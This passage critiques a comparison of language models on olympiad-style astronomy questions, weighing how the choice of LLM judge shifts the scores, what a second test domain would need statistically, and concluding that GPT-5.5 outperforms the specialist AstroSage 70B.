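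The choice of judge is a bigger problem. With GPT-5 as judge, AstroSage 70B leads GPT-OSS 20B by half a point, but with Claude it trails by 12.5 points. More astronomy questions wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Claude didn't judge Llama 3.1 70B, but it scored two of the five models it did judge at least 10 points higher than GPT-5 did. A similar increase for Llama would remove nearly all of AstroSage's lead over it.

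Even a secure lead wouldn't show that AstroSage is especially suited to astronomy, because Lama and colleagues tested no other subject. Its training might have improved its scientific reasoning in general. They would need to test a second domain, such as chemistry olympiad questions, to find out. If AstroSage had no lead there, the gaps would differ by 7.35 points, but the margin of error would be 8.9 points with 204 questions in each domain and a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 600 questions per domain. The difference still wouldn't be evidence about architecture, because the comparison doesn't separate a model's design from its training.

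The scores therefore support only the narrow claim that AstroSage 70B probably does somewhat better than Llama 3.1 70B on olympiad-style astronomy questions when GPT-5 is the judge. The evidence that GPT-5.5 does better than AstroSage is much stronger, since it leads by 37 points with one judge and 33 with the other. For an astronomer who wants correct answers to questions like these and can send them to an outside service, GPT-5.5 is a better choice than the specialist model.
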